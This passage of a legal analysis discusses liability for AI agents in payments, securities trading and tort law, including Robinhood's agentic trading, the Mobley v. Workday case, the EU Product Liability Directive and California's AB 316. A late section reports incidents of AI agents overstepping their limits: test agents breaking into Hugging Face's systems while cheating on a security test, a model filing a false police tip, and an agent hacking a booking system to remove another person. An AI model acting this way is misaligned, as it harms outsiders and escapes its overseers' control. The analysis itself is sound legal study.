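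Britain might change its payment law directly. HM Treasury asked in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) whether rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI agents. The government had already committed to removing the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, can write more flexible ones. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published its response by mid-November. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* that the existing checks "were designed for human-initiated payments" and don't suit an AI agent making several purchases.

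### How trading rules accept a machine's decision

Securities regulators stopped assuming years ago that a person decides on every order. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and for how many shares, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to an exchange doesn't count. The definition covers both a fixed algorithm that buys whenever a price falls by 2% and an AI agent that picks its own trades.

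The law makes the investment firm responsible for the program. The firm must test it away from live markets, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Once it is running, the firm must monitor it and limit the price and size of its orders. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

Firms also send regulators a report on each transaction. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies who or what carried it out. The firm identifies an algorithm by a code it has assigned. A regulator who notices a strange trade can use the code to ask the firm which program made it, how the firm tested that program and who allowed it to run. The rules can therefore allow trades that no person chose, because the regulator can still find the people who approved the program.

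#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

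A failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed on 1 August 2012 why such controls matter. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had missed one of eight servers when Knight installed new code. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived that morning, that server began sending out orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

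While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's software made some four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The company lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

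The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule. Because the rule required working controls, the SEC didn't need to show that anyone at Knight wanted the trades or even knew about them.

All of Knight's software followed fixed rules, yet people could not work out in time what it was doing. An AI agent could be harder to diagnose, which makes an automatic loss limit more valuable because it can stop the trading before anyone understands the cause.

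Even firms with these duties don't always meet them. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) cites a 2025 FCA review that found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing at algorithmic trading firms. It also describes the investment firm Two Sigma's $90 million settlement with the SEC in January 2025, after a researcher changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The article argues that accountability in such firms now rests more on the design of the system than on individual trades. That works if someone inside the firm controls the design, but a retail customer may bring an AI agent that the broker has never examined.

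### Robinhood lets customers bring their own AI agents

The US broker Robinhood (2026) announced such a service on 27 May. Customers connect an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate account, and the AI agent can trade only with the money in that account. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the AI agent can still read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including their numbers, balances and order histories. The separate account therefore limits how much money the AI agent can lose but does little to prevent it from revealing the customer's information.

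Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the available tool calls. One simulates an order and returns warnings, another places an order, and another cancels it. The service began with share trading. According to Finder, a comparison site, it has since added options, cryptocurrency, and AI agents that run inside Robinhood's own app.

Customers can review trades before the AI agent places them. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says approvals are on by default, though Finder describes them as still rolling out. Customers can also tell the agent to trade without asking. Either way, Robinhood's terms attribute the decision to the customer: "all investment decisions are yours".

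Two of Robinhood's examples show how much that phrase covers. In one, a customer asks the AI agent to buy $100 of a particular share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. She has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, so her instruction works much like a fixed algorithm. In the other, she asks for a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, so she has chosen only the theme and the AI agent chooses the companies. The contract treats both sets of trades as her decisions.

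Suppose she puts $5,000 in the account and makes the second request. The AI agent spends all of it on shares in one small company, which then fall by 60%, so she loses $3,000. Controls of the kind Knight lacked would not have blocked the order, because it was small and at the market price. Those controls protect brokers and markets from runaway orders but don't check whether an investment suits the customer.

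Nobody in this arrangement clearly has the duties that MiFID II gives a trading firm. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside AI agents. The customer isn't an investment firm, and she probably couldn't test the AI agent properly. The developer built a general-purpose model and may not know that she is trading with it. Under the EU's reporting rules, a broker handling a similar order would normally report the customer as the buyer. The field for an algorithm covers only decisions made within the firm, so the AI agent wouldn't appear in the report.

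Robinhood's position is easiest to defend when the customer chooses an outside AI agent and approves each trade. It is harder to defend when the customer uses an AI agent inside Robinhood's app, because Robinhood then supplies the agent, the tools and the interface, and can't easily claim to be uninvolved. These built-in agents come equipped to scan the market and trade, and Robinhood plans to let them research and trade continuously.

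Other brokers, including IG Group, eToro and ThinkMarkets, are making similar connections, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). The paper also quotes Robinhood as saying that customers are "solely responsible" for what their AI agents do. By August, Robinhood's service had attracted interest from at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the AI agent did. A record of both could help the customer in a dispute with the agent's developer, even if Robinhood's terms prevent a claim against it.

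### Who is the adviser, and who is the broker?

The customer's contract doesn't determine who needs a regulator's permission. The US Investment Advisers Act broadly covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Lawyers writing on LexBlog point out that if choosing trades for a customer is investment advice, the adviser could be the developer, the company running the AI agent or a firm that licenses it to customers. An adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, so which of them is the adviser would affect who has to answer for the $3,000 loss.

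The developer can argue that it sells a general tool and that the customer chose to use it for investing. This is reasonable for a model that explains what a bond is. It is less convincing if the developer advertises the model as a stock-picker, charges for it and lets it choose shares for a customer whose finances it can access. Robinhood can argue that it only carries out orders in a self-directed account, although that would be less persuasive for the AI agents in its own app.

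The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Robinhood is already a registered broker, but it is unclear whether companies that supply the AI agent or connect it to the market also need to register. LexBlog expects the SEC to decide case by case who counts as an adviser, and compares the situation with cryptocurrency, where years of litigation failed to settle whether software developers answer for what people do with their software.

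A developer could reduce the uncertainty by barring its model from choosing investments, and a broker could do so by accepting only AI agents that it has tested. But testing an agent might make the broker responsible for it. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, asks whether a broker that supports connections to a particular AI agent has implicitly approved it. If so, a broker that checks nothing could have less liability than one that tries to protect its customers. Regulators could avoid this by requiring every broker that offers such connections to do basic testing.

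### What the Bank of England and the FCA have said

The Bank of England mainly worries about many AI agents doing the same thing at once. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents responding alike to the same events could worsen a market panic. The risk may already be growing among retail traders, since Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections supported Claude.

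The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of AI agents lead to this herding. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its simulations.

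Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules were not written with autonomous AI agents in mind. In her published speech, she applied this to both payments and trading. According to Adoni, she added in the discussion afterwards that human review was unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. She suggested considering market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading, or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a crash.

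Breeden's point is strongest for firms that trade in large volumes. Reviewing 2,000 orders at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, most of a US trading day. A retail customer whose AI agent proposes three trades a day can easily review them all, so her point doesn't give brokers a good reason to drop approvals for retail customers. Those approvals won't prevent herding, though, because each customer sees only their own order and can't tell that thousands of others are about to approve the same trade.

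The FCA has focused more on customers. Carolan reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants investors to understand these systems, firms to keep accountability clear, and people to provide the right level of oversight. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, co-wrote a paper on payments that discusses a "know your agent" check. A firm would ask whom the AI agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority was documented, what records exist of its actions, and who is liable. The check would have helped with the $480 flight if it had revealed the $200 limit to the bank before the payment.

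British brokers also have to follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Carolan warns of a conflict of interest if a broker earns a fee on each trade, because an AI agent can trade at any hour and may trade far more often than its owner would. A broker that charged £1 a trade would earn £10 from a customer who made ten trades in a month, and £600 if her AI agent made 600. Even if she had agreed to be responsible for every trade, the FCA could still ask the broker why it thought the service was good for her.

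## Dividing liability for harm among users, deployers and developers

Unlike a broker's customer, people injured by somebody else's AI agent often have no contract with its user, deployer or developer, and no payment rule settles in advance who must compensate them. They must rely mainly on tort law, the part of civil law that determines when one person must pay for harm to another.

Suppose a hotel manager tells an AI agent, "Plan Saturday's dinner for 40 and order what the kitchen needs. One guest is allergic to sesame." The usual salad dressing is out of stock, so the agent orders another brand and marks the salad as sesame-free on the menu. The new dressing contains tahini, which is made from sesame. The chef trusts the menu, and the guest is hospitalized, at a cost of $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

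Her lawyer would work through five questions in order:

1. Who was harmed, and what did they lose? The guest suffered a physical injury, which gives her the widest choice of claims. If the chef had noticed the tahini and thrown the salad away, only the hotel would have lost money, and it would have to rely mostly on its contract with the developer.
2. Which acts led to the harm? The AI agent changed the dressing and labelled the menu, and the chef served the salad without reading the bottle.
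3. Who controlled each act? The hotel let the AI agent substitute ingredients without approval, and the developer decided how it checks them.
4. Which legal basis reaches each of these people?
5. Which defences do they have left?

The third question is easy to answer wrongly because the person nearest the harm is the easiest to find. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may fall on whoever was closest, regardless of how much control that person had. They recount that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The chef should have read the bottle, but he didn't choose the dressing or decide that nobody would check the AI agent's substitutions.

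The fourth question usually comes down to these legal bases:

| Legal basis | Whom it usually reaches | What the guest must prove | What the AI agent's unforeseen choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any person or company that was careless | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | It may be harder to show what a careful company would have done |
| Vicarious liability | The employer of a person who did wrong | A wrong by an employee at work | Software isn't an employee, so its choice doesn't count as a wrong |
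| Product liability | The developer, as manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm | Less, because the main issue is how safe the product was |

### Negligence when nobody foresaw the act

Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and don't require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it came about. It therefore doesn't help the hotel much to argue, correctly, that nobody could have predicted this substitution. Anyone who lets software swap ingredients can foresee that it will one day swap in an allergen. The argument would be stronger if the kind of harm were surprising, for example if the AI agent had broken into the supplier's computers while planning a dinner.

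A deliberate act by another person can sometimes break the causal link between one party's carelessness and the harm. If a cook had poured tahini into the dressing out of spite, the hotel might not be liable for having chosen a careless supplier. This rule doesn't fit an AI agent's choice well, because no other person made the choice and the deployer took on the risk that the agent would choose badly.

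Mukherjee and Chang are more pessimistic. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request may be too general to make her directly liable. Other forms of copyright liability require knowledge or the ability to supervise, and she may have had neither. The example shows a difficulty, but it depends on features of copyright law. In a negligence claim, the question would be whether somebody should have restricted what the software could copy.

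#### Causation when the same request can produce different acts

The guest also has to show that she would probably have been fine if the hotel had taken more care. This is difficult with software that acts differently from one run to the next. Suppose the hotel could have switched on an allergen check, and that tests give these results for every 1,000 orders with an allergy note:

- Without the check, the AI agent picks an unsafe ingredient in 10 orders.
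- With the check, it does so in 2.

The check would have prevented about 8 of every 10 unsafe orders, so it would probably have prevented this one, and the guest wins on causation. If it would have prevented only 4 of every 10, she would recover nothing under the usual test, which requires a probability above 50%.

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, thinks courts already know how to handle such cases. His *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that the patient would have recovered with better treatment. Some courts compensate such patients for the chance they lost. That approach would give the guest 40% of $60,000, or $24,000. The comparison is a good one, but the calculation depends on someone having run the tests, and usually only the companies involved can run them.

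#### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A claimant can sometimes win without knowing anything about how the software works. Jake Moffatt, the customer in the Air Canada chatbot case, needed to fly after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could pay the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days, but another page on the airline's website said it didn't give the discount after travel. In February 2024, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it). The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

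The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without asking why it gave the wrong answer. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The chatbot only answered questions, so it wasn't an AI agent, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that had also sold the customer his ticket. Air Canada's duty to the customer was easy to establish because the airline had provided the chatbot to its own customers. A company further from the injured person, such as the developer of the underlying model, would have more room to argue that it owed him no duty.

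### Vicarious liability, and companies that do an employer's job

If the chef was careless, the hotel is vicariously liable for him, even if it trained and supervised him well. It would also be liable for a human assistant who carelessly ordered the wrong dressing. But vicarious liability doesn't extend to AI agents, so the guest would have to prove that the hotel itself was careless in choosing the agent, setting it up or checking its work.

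A hotel that replaces the assistant with software could therefore become harder to sue for the same mistake. Courts could prevent this by treating the AI agent as the hotel's instrument, as they may do with contracts. Even then, they would have to decide what counts as carelessness by software, since the AI agent may check 500 labels correctly and then miss one that any cook would have caught.

Agency law can still apply to another company that takes over part of a business's work. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are using this theory to sue Workday, which sells software for screening applications. They say the software disproportionately screened out applicants who were Black, female, disabled or over 40. Their main claim is disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

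In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of Mobley's lawsuit against Workday continue. The court held that Workday could be liable as the legal agent of the employers that used its software, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", the court wrote. Mobley alleged that several rejections had reached him in the middle of the night, which suggested that no person had made them.

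The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, not its software. According to the National Law Review, the court thought many software vendors don't qualify as agents because employers haven't delegated any traditional employer function to them. Under this theory, a company that sells spreadsheets to a recruiter would not be liable, even if the recruiter used one to reject people unfairly.

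#### The latest rulings in *Mobley*

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss newer parts of the lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs proceed with their claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the proper procedure to add it.

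Workday argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if its customer, the employer, wasn't. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the judge disagreed, because a company acting as an employer's legal agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. A developer whose software does part of a customer's job can therefore be liable even if the customer that deployed it isn't, though the developer's liability doesn't by itself clear the customer.

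Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that Lin had since refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

The next dispute is about causation and whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that customers switch on and configure the disputed features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The company also says the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

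Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the similar outcomes in that comparison don't show whether the software changed who got through. Workday has a stronger point about evidence, because the applicants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Product liability focuses on the thing that caused the harm. In the United States, a manufacturer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

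AI agents are not made on a production line, where a single copy can come out defective. Herbosch admits that the distinction fits AI poorly, but argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under this approach, if the hotel's AI agent had learned from ingredient lists that left out sesame, its developer would be liable without proof of carelessness. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate, since no data set covers everything and the developer may never have specified what the data should contain.

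The EU's broader rule, Directive 2024/2853 (the new Product Liability Directive), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and expressly covers software, including AI. The law firm Covington (2025) lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount among the losses people can claim for. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases they presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise.

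Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. An unforeseen choice by the product is therefore no defence in itself, and may help to prove the defect. The developer can still argue that the defect didn't exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from software or updates that remained under its control. In most countries, it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

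In the EU, the hotel guest could therefore bring a claim against the developer without finding out which engineer made a mistake. Unless the hotel had substantially modified the AI agent, it would be a deployer and not a manufacturer, so she would still need a negligence or contract claim against it.

But the Directive would not compensate the design studio for its $10,400 paper subscription, because it covers only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination either, so someone in Mobley's position in Europe would have to sue under other law. Free open-source software supplied outside any business is also exempt.

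#### Whether the Directive is in force

Member states have to make the Directive part of their national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills in June. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that, after a correction to the original text, the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

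Anyone relying on the Directive therefore has to check when the product was released and when the country's own law took effect. If the hotel's AI agent went on sale in 2025, the older rules probably apply, unless the developer has since changed it so much that it counts as a new product. If the country missed the deadline, the guest generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but a court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as it could.

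### What California's AB 316 leaves to argue about

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, put this rule in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

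It is simple, but less powerful than it may appear, because the guest still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The section also preserves every other defence. An amendment of 2 September 2025 clarified this, as the California Legislature records in its analysis of the bill. If the hotel were in California, it couldn't tell the court, "The AI agent chose the dressing, so we didn't cause the injury." It could still argue that:

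- no careful hotel would have foreseen the harm, for instance because the supplier's page listed no sesame
- the dressing didn't cause the reaction, because another dish also contained sesame
- the developer, the supplier or the guest was partly to blame.

A defendant could use the first of these arguments to bring back much of what AB 316 excludes, by avoiding the word "autonomously" and saying that the AI agent's behaviour was so unusual that nobody could have foreseen it. Courts will have to separate claims about who acted from claims about what a careful company could have expected. The hotel's evidence should therefore be about the risk, such as test results and earlier incidents, and the fact that the software acted autonomously shouldn't count.

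The section defines AI much as the EU AI Act does, so the definition probably excludes fixed algorithms such as System A. Their owners could hardly have used this defence anyway.

### Does tort law need more than small repairs?

Herbosch argues that existing law can handle most AI agents because they mostly resemble other products. Many scholars disagree because they think AI is too opaque and unpredictable. Herbosch sees special difficulties mainly in very complex systems and in those whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer, and he proposes targeted changes to address them.

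Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that "essential legal liability gaps" remain, especially for the companies that build models. A developer is usually further from the injured person than the deployer is. It may have sold a general-purpose model that dozens of other companies adapted, and it can blame the harm on their changes. If the model is free to download, the developer may not even know who is using it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* asks who should pay if a business builds an AI agent on such a model, runs it in somebody else's cloud and harms another company.

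Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to people who have lost only money, without injury or property damage, and AI agents that work through websites and accounts will mostly cause losses of this kind. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also worked on *Law-Following AI*, defends negligence law but thinks its present limits leave out some important cases. He would extend developers' duty of care to financial and emotional harm if a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

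#### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Both rules can lead a company to take the same precautions, but if harm still occurs, the victims are compensated only under strict liability.

Suppose the developer of the hotel's AI agent could pay people $500,000 a year to check every ingredient change for allergens. If the checks would prevent 20 injuries a year costing $60,000 each, skipping them would save $500,000 but cause $1.2 million in harm. The developer would be negligent if it skipped them, and under strict liability it would save money by checking. If the checks would prevent only five injuries a year, they would cost more than the $300,000 in harm they avoided, so a company that considered only costs wouldn't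 introduce them under either rule. But strict liability would require the developer to compensate the five injured people, who would bear their own losses under negligence.

Strict liability is attractive to anyone who wants injured people compensated, and it spares the injured from having to prove what a careful developer would have done. Its main drawback is that the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. An AI agent that helps a thousand kitchens avoid allergens may save far more people than it injures, but the developer can't charge the people it saved and might stop offering the product.

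In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason to prefer negligence for models with many uses. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would instead have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Calo accepts that this is harder, particularly while nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are, but thinks negligence claims can still push companies to test better, as they have in computer security.

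The best objection to negligence is that an injured person can't see inside the model to find out what went wrong. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, replies that the injured person often won't need to. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models, which would let a claimant take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model behaves much as a criminal would or is clearly less safe than people can legitimately expect.

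This seems the most practical fix for American law, because it helps claimants when the failure is obvious without making developers pay for every unlucky outcome. It works well for an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems, but less well for one that slightly misjudges thousands of job applications, where no single result looks like a malfunction. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should share it if their choices contributed to the harm.

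Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' risks or publish what they find, because the findings could be used against them. Law360 reported in June that the judge in *Mobley* let Workday withhold its bias-testing data, holding that attorney-client privilege protected it. The applicants now have to prove bias without the tests most likely to reveal it, though a company may have good reasons to test with its lawyers' help. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace rules requiring outside experts to check models before release.

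### When one company's AI agent hires another's

The hotel case had one AI agent. Suppose its developer, Company X, had built it to give parts of the job to other companies' AI agents. It picks Company Y's menu-planning agent, which asks Company Z's ingredient-lookup agent for a replacement dressing. Nobody at the hotel or Company X chose Company Y or has heard of Company Z.

The guest still has a good claim against the hotel, which served her the food. The hotel will want to recover some of the money, and she may need another defendant if the hotel can't pay. Any of these accounts would explain what happened:

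- X's agent asked for a dinner for 40 and left out the allergy.
- X's agent passed on the allergy, but Y's agent asked Z's only for "a similar dressing under $8".
- Z's agent received the full question and answered that the dressing contained no sesame.

Srinivasan argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that present liability rules assume a single AI agent with a known developer. Under the component parts doctrine in American product liability law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a product that somebody else assembled badly, unless the maker took a substantial part in the assembly. A court would know how to apply this to a car with faulty brakes, because an engineer selected the brakes before anyone sold the car. In the hotel's case, software assembled the "product" while running, and may use a different combination next Saturday. X never specified the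 combination, so it isn't obvious that X is the assembler.

There is still a decent argument that X is the assembler. X decided that its software could choose outside AI agents, and from what range. That was a design decision, and X could have limited the choice to companies it had tested. The argument is weaker if the hotel connected Y's agent itself. Even if X is the assembler, a court would have to decide whether Z's agent was a sound component. If the agent correctly answered the question it received, and that question didn't mention sesame, Z did nothing wrong.

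#### Sharing the loss without a record

If several parties' carelessness contributed to one injury, the law can hold them jointly liable. Suppose a court finds the hotel 20% responsible for the $60,000 ($12,000), X 50% ($30,000) and Y 30% ($18,000). Under full joint liability, the guest can collect the whole $60,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. If each party owes only its own share and Y has gone bankrupt, she gets $42,000.

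Either way, the court needs evidence to hold each company responsible and to set the percentages. Srinivasan points out that most systems with several AI agents don't provide it, because nobody recorded the instructions and data passed between agents. X might have a log of what its agent sent, but it would cover only the first handoff. If Y kept no log, the court couldn't tell whether the allergy information was lost at Y or Z's agent gave a wrong answer.

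Courts have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet hit his eye. The court made each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. This depended on both hunters having been careless. In the hotel's case, two of the three companies may have done nothing wrong, so making all of them prove their innocence would be harder to justify.

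AB 316 stops each company from using its software's autonomy as a defence. The law's wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so the hotel, X, Y and Z should all lose that defence. Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't specify which company loses it when several companies' systems interact, but I read the wording as covering all of them. The law has no rule for dividing the loss among the companies.

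Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose such a rule. One option is to presume that the developer of the AI agent that coordinated the work is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise. This would suit the hotel's case well because X, unlike the guest, can decide which other agents its software may use, require their developers to keep records, and make them agree to repay losses they cause. The presumption would also give X a strong reason to record each handoff, using the identity and logging standards now being developed.

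Companies can agree by contract in advance how to divide some of the liability. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers that buy AI screening tools to check who will cover losses and whether they may audit the software, and a hotel could do the same with X. But such a contract only moves the loss between the companies and can't reduce what the guest can claim from them.

### Acts that nobody asked for

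In the hotel's case, someone wanted a dinner and got a bad one, but in three incidents in 2026, AI agents did things to outsiders that no user had asked for.

#### An OpenAI model enters Hugging Face's systems

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a security test. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios, which reads the request as a sign of possible investigations under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, though such a request isn't an accusation. Neither article reports that OpenAI has accepted legal liability or that Hugging Face has sued.

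OpenAI built the model, ran it and set the test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Only a supplier of the test environment might perhaps share the blame. The defendant is therefore easier to identify than Stan (2026) suggested in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, written after this incident and similar ones involving Anthropic's models, which said that nobody could yet say who was liable. If a claim came under California law, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the model's autonomy.

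The legal basis for a claim is uncertain. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, which OpenAI apparently lacked. The EU's new Directive wouldn't help a company, and the incident happened during a test rather than after a sale. Hugging Face could claim negligence, but it would have to show that it suffered a loss the law compensates and that OpenAI's containment fell short of what a careful developer would have used. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make inadequate containment much easier to show, because breaking into another company's systems closely resembles a crime.

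Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard team that Farrar interviewed, propose borrowing from the old English law of animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and an AI system that drives cars to a pit bull. They compare a widely copied open model to a fox, which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous systems with no accountable owner to wolves.

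The Hugging Face incident, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, looks more like the case of an escaped pit bull, because everybody knows whose model it was. The common law traditionally made owners strictly liable for a dog's attack if they already knew the dog was dangerous. On that approach, a developer might be excused for the first break-in by a model under test, but would find a second much harder to defend.

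#### A Claude model sends police a false tip

Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the incident and other unintended acts in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

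Anthropic took practical responsibility by disclosing the act and changing how it tests models, but that is different from admitting liability. A tort claim would have little to compensate, because the tip apparently took up only a little police time. If officers had acted on it and questioned an innocent person, that person might have had a claim. Anthropic's delay in finding out about the tip would then have counted against it, because a developer that finds out within an hour can warn the police before anyone acts. Criminal laws against false reports wouldn't easily apply, since they generally punish people who know their report is false.

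#### A place in a full gym class

Axios reports that a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Axios does not mention a lawsuit or anyone accepting responsibility.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in the other two incidents, the user here was a member of the public who wanted a place in a class for himself. He could reasonably have expected the AI agent to join a waiting list or watch for cancellations. He would be in a much worse position if he knew that it had removed somebody else from the class and he went anyway. The developer would have to explain why its agent treated a full class as an obstacle to remove, and whoever ran the booking system might have to explain its security. The person who lost her place could blame all three, but she would be suing over the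 price of one class.

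## Tracing an AI agent to a person, and what to do when that fails

The person who lost her place in the gym class can sue the user only if she finds out whose AI agent removed her. The booking system's log may show nothing more than a request from an internet address. To get from that request to a person, she needs somebody to have recorded:

- the principal's identity
- the AI agent's identity, including who runs it and which version
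- the scope of its authority and the date it ends
- each onward delegation to another AI agent
- each act and its result.

A delegation record covers the first four, and a log of the AI agent's actions covers the fifth. The six questions that Blycha and colleagues want answered for every act of an AI agent work well as a checklist for such records:

| Question | What good records contribute | What they leave open |
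|---|---|---|
| For whom did the AI agent act? | The principal's verified name | Whether a thief was using that name |
| With what authority? | The limits, the expiry date and every handover | Whether a vague instruction covered the act |
| Did that person have legal capacity? | Proof of age or of company registration | Any other reason the person couldn't agree |
| What rights and obligations followed? | A copy of the terms accepted | What the terms mean |
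| Can anyone enforce them? | A name and address for court papers | Whether the person has any money |
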